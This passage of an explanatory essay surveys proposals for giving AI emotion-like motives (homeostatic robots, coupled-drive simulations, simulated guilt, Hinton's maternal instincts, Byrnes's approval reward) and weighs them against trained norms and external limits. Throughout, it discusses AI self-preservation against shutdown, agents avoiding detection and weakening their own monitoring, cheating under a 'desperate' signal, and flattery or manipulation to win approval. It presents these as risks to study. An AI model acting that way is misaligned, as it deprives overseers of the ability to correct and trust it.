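| Commitment | Keeps a person to their word when breaking it would pay | Can also keep a feud going | A lock that only somebody else can open |

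The economist Robert Frank explained how emotion creates commitment in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Suppose a thief wants a briefcase, and its owner would lose more in wages by going to court than the briefcase is worth. A calculating owner would let the matter drop, so the thief can safely steal from him. But the thief will leave the briefcase alone if its owner is known for a bad temper and would go to court anyway. Guilt can help people in a similar way, because others want a business partner who would feel too guilty to cheat, provided they can recognize one. Frank thought they often can, because sincere emotion is hard to fake.

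A chatbot can easily produce sincere-sounding words, so its promises are weak evidence of what it will do. A technical restriction is better evidence. For example, if a payment system releases money only after a second person approves, nobody has to judge whether the AI meant what it said.

The other substitutes are harder to build than the table may suggest. A check for signs of harm has to recognize harm in situations its designers never imagined, and the AI also has to give the result enough weight. For example, a debt-collecting program might correctly identify every letter from a desperate family but keep collecting because it gives their distress too little weight.

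### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Damasio suggested making outcomes matter to robots by giving them vulnerable bodies and the goal of preserving themselves. Living things have to keep temperature, energy and other bodily states within safe limits, a process called *homeostasis*. In Damasio's view, feelings are the mind's way of registering how well this is going. A robot that had to keep itself intact would have something like feelings, which it could use to evaluate what it does.

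A robot that looks after itself may still not care about anyone else. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, argued that it also needs empathy. Most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognize emotions and respond suitably. The group thinks this promotes sociopathic behaviour, because a sociopath can do the same. Crable reports in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that Damasio's alternative is an AI that acts "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

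Damasio has a patent on one version of the idea. The AI would treat certain internal variables as its "health" and try to keep them balanced. Undesired actions would upset the balance and desired actions would restore it. But developers would still have to specify which actions are undesired, the same problem they face when writing an ordinary reward function.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built a small working example in simulation. The simplest version imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Two agents each have either high or low energy, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. Only one agent, the possessor, has food. It can eat the food, which makes its own energy high, or pass it, which makes its partner's energy high. The simulation ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps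 in a row.

The possessor learns to reduce its *drive*, a number that is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. If this is all it cares about, it should never share, because passing the food carries a risk of low energy that eating avoids. In another version, the partner's drive counts too, at half weight:

*D* = *D*(possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

If the possessor has high energy and the partner has low energy, the total drive is 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.0, or 1.55. Eating the food leaves the total unchanged, while passing it usually lowers the total to about 0.08. Agents with this coupled drive learned to share, but agents that could see their partner's energy without it affecting their own drive did not.

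In a later experiment, the possessor could not see the partner's energy directly, only an "expression" made up of five numbers that depended on that energy. It learned to read these expressions from how its own varied with its own energy. The table shows the results in a world where the possessor also had to fetch and carry the food.

| Possessor's design | Average number of steps before the game ended |
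|---|---|
| It observed the partner's need but had no stake in it | 342–356 |
| It had a stake in the partner's need but did not observe it | 2,147 |
| It observed the need and had a stake in it | 2,625–2,812 |

The researchers rewarded the possessor for its partner's welfare, so the benefit of giving it a stake follows almost directly from the design. The more informative result is that knowing the partner's need had no effect by itself, much as understanding a victim does not stop a swindler. The experiment also shows that helping doesn't require feeling. In the food-sharing world, the possessor was controlled by a network with only 16 units per layer, and hardly anyone would think it felt compassion.

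Machines and people may not be able to understand each other's internal states by comparing them with their own. The two simulated agents expressed their energy levels in exactly the same way, but a robot's low battery has little in common with a person's grief.

### Whether care can emerge by itself

Yoshida and Man built concern for others into their agents. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) suggest that such concern could develop without being built in. They imagine a machine that can be irreversibly damaged and therefore tries to keep as many future options open as it can. It does this by maximizing its *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later, which falls to zero if the agent is destroyed.

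Over a long period, such a machine would do better with capable partners nearby, so it would have a reason to protect them. It might even come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. The researchers also expect it to be cautious about drastic actions, because it would have learned that some losses are permanent.

The existing evidence does not favour this prediction. In the third of Yoshida and Man's worlds, both agents could move around and fetch food, but either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Each would have benefited from a helpful partner, yet agents without the coupled drive never learned to help. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these agents showed no care. Mutual vulnerability has not been enough so far, though a richer world and longer training might change the result.

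Even if care emerged in this way, it might last only as long as the machine needed people. A robot that depends on human engineers for repairs has a reason to keep them healthy. If robots could repair each other, that reason would disappear.

### Simulated guilt

*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) also simulates a simple form of guilt, in agents that repeatedly choose between cooperating with a partner and exploiting it. Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* describes the simulations, in which 900 agents used six strategies. In one strategy, an agent that had exploited its partner gave up points until it cooperated again, but only if the partner also gave up points for its own bad behaviour. Agents sometimes copied neighbours with higher scores. In many simulations, especially when guilt took away few points and agents dealt only with their neighbours,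 this strategy spread until most agents used it and cooperation was the norm.

Simulated guilt supports cooperation only when agents limit it to partners who also show guilt. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), cooperation did not emerge in earlier models when agents made amends regardless of what their partners did, because others could exploit them. This limit makes simulated guilt a poor safeguard for people. An AI would stop feeling guilty towards anyone who showed no guilt, and the people who most need protection may have no way to retaliate.

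The agents also lost points that affected their success. Sarita Rosenstock, a philosopher who has studied the evolution of guilt, told Science News that it is hard to say what would count as a real penalty for an AI. A present-day chatbot can apologize without losing anything, and one with bad motives could apologize and then offend again.

### The danger of a will to survive

The most serious objection to vulnerable machines is that they would have a reason to resist people. An agent seeking empowerment would try to avoid permanent shutdown. Man and Damasio, quoted in Mind Matters (2020), thought a robot that wanted to survive might find creative solutions to the problems it met. If one of those problems were an engineer trying to switch it off, the robot might find creative ways to stop the engineer.

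Christov-Moore and colleagues would build AI from the start with the motives to stay alive and to get more control. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, considers these motives a threat. He predicts that any smart AI agent will soon develop both as subgoals (Fortune, 2025).

They accept that such a machine might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful AI with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares our priorities. But a machine could have a stake in the world without having a stake in human welfare. Two people in a lifeboat are both vulnerable to thirst, and if there is only enough water for one, that gives them a reason to fight. Threatening to shut the machine down whenever it misbehaves would not solve the problem either, because it might only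 learn to avoid detection, as Crable points out.

Designers could keep the concern for others and leave out the concern for self. Yoshida and Man's formula doesn't require an agent to have a drive to look after itself. Their agents did use their own states to learn to read their partners, but a chatbot could learn to recognize human distress from examples instead. It would then have a reason to help but no built-in reason to survive, although it might still resist shutdown because it can't help anyone once it is off.

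### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025 Hinton called for AI with something like maternal instincts. He argued that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. According to Zhao (2025), he explained that a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying, that hormones reward her for looking after it, and that she genuinely cares. Hinton was still making the proposal in mid-2026, when it set off a dispute among cognitive scientists, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026).

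In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, Hinton argues that a superintelligence that could rewrite its own code would not want to remove its maternal instinct. Most mothers, he says, would refuse to switch off their concern for their babies because they know what would happen to the babies. This is a good argument, since an agent that cares about an outcome usually has a reason to go on caring. But by the same reasoning, if developers instilled a slightly wrong kind of care, the AI would have a reason to protect that too.

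Hinton thinks that only other advanced AIs could restrain a "rogue mother". This would help only if most of them had turned out well.

The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a crying baby can make its mother get up at night but can't overrule her about anything important. Hinton says we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother" (quoted by TechCentral.ie). Adults might reasonably want to be able to fire an AI. TechCentral.ie objects that the metaphor is sexist because it assumes that care and self-sacrifice are feminine. Hinton could answer by talking about parents instead, but the problem of control would remain.

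Hinton has not yet proposed a mechanism to test. According to Entrepreneur, he said that researchers should work on creating such an AI, but that he did not know how to do it technically.

### Byrnes's approval reward

Steven Byrnes expects superintelligence to be ruthless by default, so he has tried to work out what keeps most people from being ruthless. He thinks social rewards built into the human brain do this, and that two of them matter most.

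Byrnes's *sympathy reward* makes it pleasant when other people feel good and unpleasant when they feel bad. He thinks it would be dangerous on its own in a powerful AI, which might drug everyone into permanent bliss, so the other reward has to restrain it.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes describes this second drive, *approval reward*. When your friend Zoe is paying attention to you, you feel good if she seems pleased with you and bad if she seems displeased. The effect then spreads to situations where you only imagine what Zoe would think, so you start to take pride in following norms even when you are alone. Byrnes thinks this happens thousands of times a day and explains much of ordinary decency. It also helps people with long-term plans. Someone saving for a car won't have the car for months, but can feel proud of saving today.

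An engineer could not reproduce this just by secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to be noticed following the rules, which it could do while still breaking them in private. Approval reward is different because the brain can respond to its own thoughts and plans, so a person can feel ashamed of merely considering a lie.

Approval reward is still a hypothesis about the brain. Byrnes suspects that small groups of cells in the hypothalamus produce it, but he has not worked out the details, and he says nobody knows how to program it. Systems that learn mainly by reinforcement would not have it unless somebody built it in. Language models already behave somewhat as if they had it, because they imitate people who do. Byrnes does not say whether much more capable models would still behave this way.

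In 2026 Byrnes examined what might go wrong if somebody copied these drives into a machine. It might care about the wrong things, such as teddy bears, or fail to care about some people. It might flatter people to win their approval or, if it were powerful enough, alter their brains so that they admired it. Human decency may also depend on a slight chance of getting caught, which a superintelligence would rarely face. Byrnes wavered on that last point but concluded that pride in being honest can survive without any risk of exposure, though only if the system develops in the right way.

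He favours building an AI that enjoys understanding things and takes pride in telling people the truth, including truths they don't want to hear. He expects even this plan to fail, but the others seem worse to him.

### What might come with compassion

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that sharing other people's feelings is a bad guide to helping them. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it draws our attention to one suffering child and away from thousands of others. We also empathise more with people who resemble us. Others can exploit our empathy, for example by using a victim's suffering to stir up hatred of a whole group. Bloom prefers a more detached concern for people's welfare, guided by reasoning.

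Artificial empathy might avoid some of these faults. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* suggests that it could reduce bias towards one's own group and *compassion fade*, the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. A program could give every person's drive the same weight in a formula like Yoshida and Man's, so that ten people in need would count ten times as much as one. But people could still exploit the system. A user who wanted an AI to break a rule could pretend to be desperate, and an AI that responds strongly to distress might be easier to fool than one that doesn't.

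Compassion may also be hard to separate from less welcome emotions. A mother who would do anything for her baby may attack someone who seems to threaten it. Byrnes believes that the same brain circuit produces sympathy for people who seem to be friends and spite toward people who seem to be enemies. A designer could make a machine treat everyone as a friend, but Byrnes suspects that people sympathize with an emotion partly by briefly simulating it, so a machine incapable of spite or anger might fail to understand people who feel them. He thinks it may need a little of each, perhaps only during training.

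A machine that really felt distress would raise a moral problem. *Artificial consciousness* reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research aimed at artificial consciousness, because a conscious machine might suffer. Metzinger and others have also discussed whether a machine could be conscious without suffering, perhaps in something like the meditative states of Buddhist tradition. That would not easily fit the proposals for vulnerable machines. In the 2025 design, when the machine makes negative predictions about its future that it can't quickly resolve, they produce "stress", which prompts it to change. If the machine feels this stress, its designers have made suffering part of how it learns, though a control signal it doesn't feel may work just as well.

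Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, considers it dangerous to try to protect the welfare of models, which developers could do much sooner. He argues that if developers tell models during training that their welfare matters, the models will become very hard to control.

The worry is reasonable, because a model that has learned that its interests count has an argument for refusing to be shut down or retrained, and people may find it moving. But developers can protect a model's welfare without teaching the model to defend it, just as laws protect animals that know nothing about them. Leaving the subject out of training would also not settle whether the model has interests. Researchers could test Suleyman's prediction by training two copies of a model, telling only one that its welfare matters, and comparing how readily they accept correction.

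His objection has less force against giving an AI concern for other people, which need not include any claim about the AI's own welfare. It applies most strongly to Man and Damasio's machines, which are designed around concern for themselves.

### Trained norms and outside limits

Developers already try to make AI behave well without giving it feelings. One method, training it on written norms, doesn't depend on whether the model feels anything. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model write an answer, criticize it according to a written principle, and then revise it. They trained the model on the revised answers. Next, a model judged which of two answers fitted the principles better, and these judgements became the reward for further training.

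An AI guided by norms may still depend on functional emotions. Adding a "desperate" signal to Claude made it cheat more, and adding a "calm" signal made it cheat less, even though its training had not changed. Developers who rely on norms may therefore also need to watch for internal states that weaken their effect.

Companies test trained norms every day on chatbots, so this method has far more evidence than any proposal for artificial emotions. But most of that evidence comes from conversation. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports a warning from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford that efforts to align AI fall dangerously short in robots. The researchers want more thorough frameworks to ensure that robots do no harm.

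External limits restrict what an AI system can do, regardless of its goals. A program without permission to transfer money cannot ruin a family by doing so, even if it is callous. Other limits include having a separate program watch for dangerous actions and requiring a person to approve anything irreversible. A person can also supply the empathy that the machine lacks. For instance, an official who reviews an AI's decision to stop someone's benefits may notice that the claimant has just been widowed.

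This help has drawbacks. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* cites research in which people working with AI used it as a scapegoat, which made it unclear who was responsible. It also cites tentative findings that people and AI together sometimes do worse at medical diagnosis than AI alone.

Limits also fail if the system can remove them. OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission, so the people who set a limit have to make sure the system can't change it. That is possible with current agents, at least in principle. Nobody has tested whether it would work against an AI much more capable than its overseers, and a full test would be dangerous because the AI might get past the limit. Built-in concern for others is hard to test for the same reason. An AI could behave kindly for years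 while people could still switch it off, and its designers still wouldn't know what it would do once nobody could.
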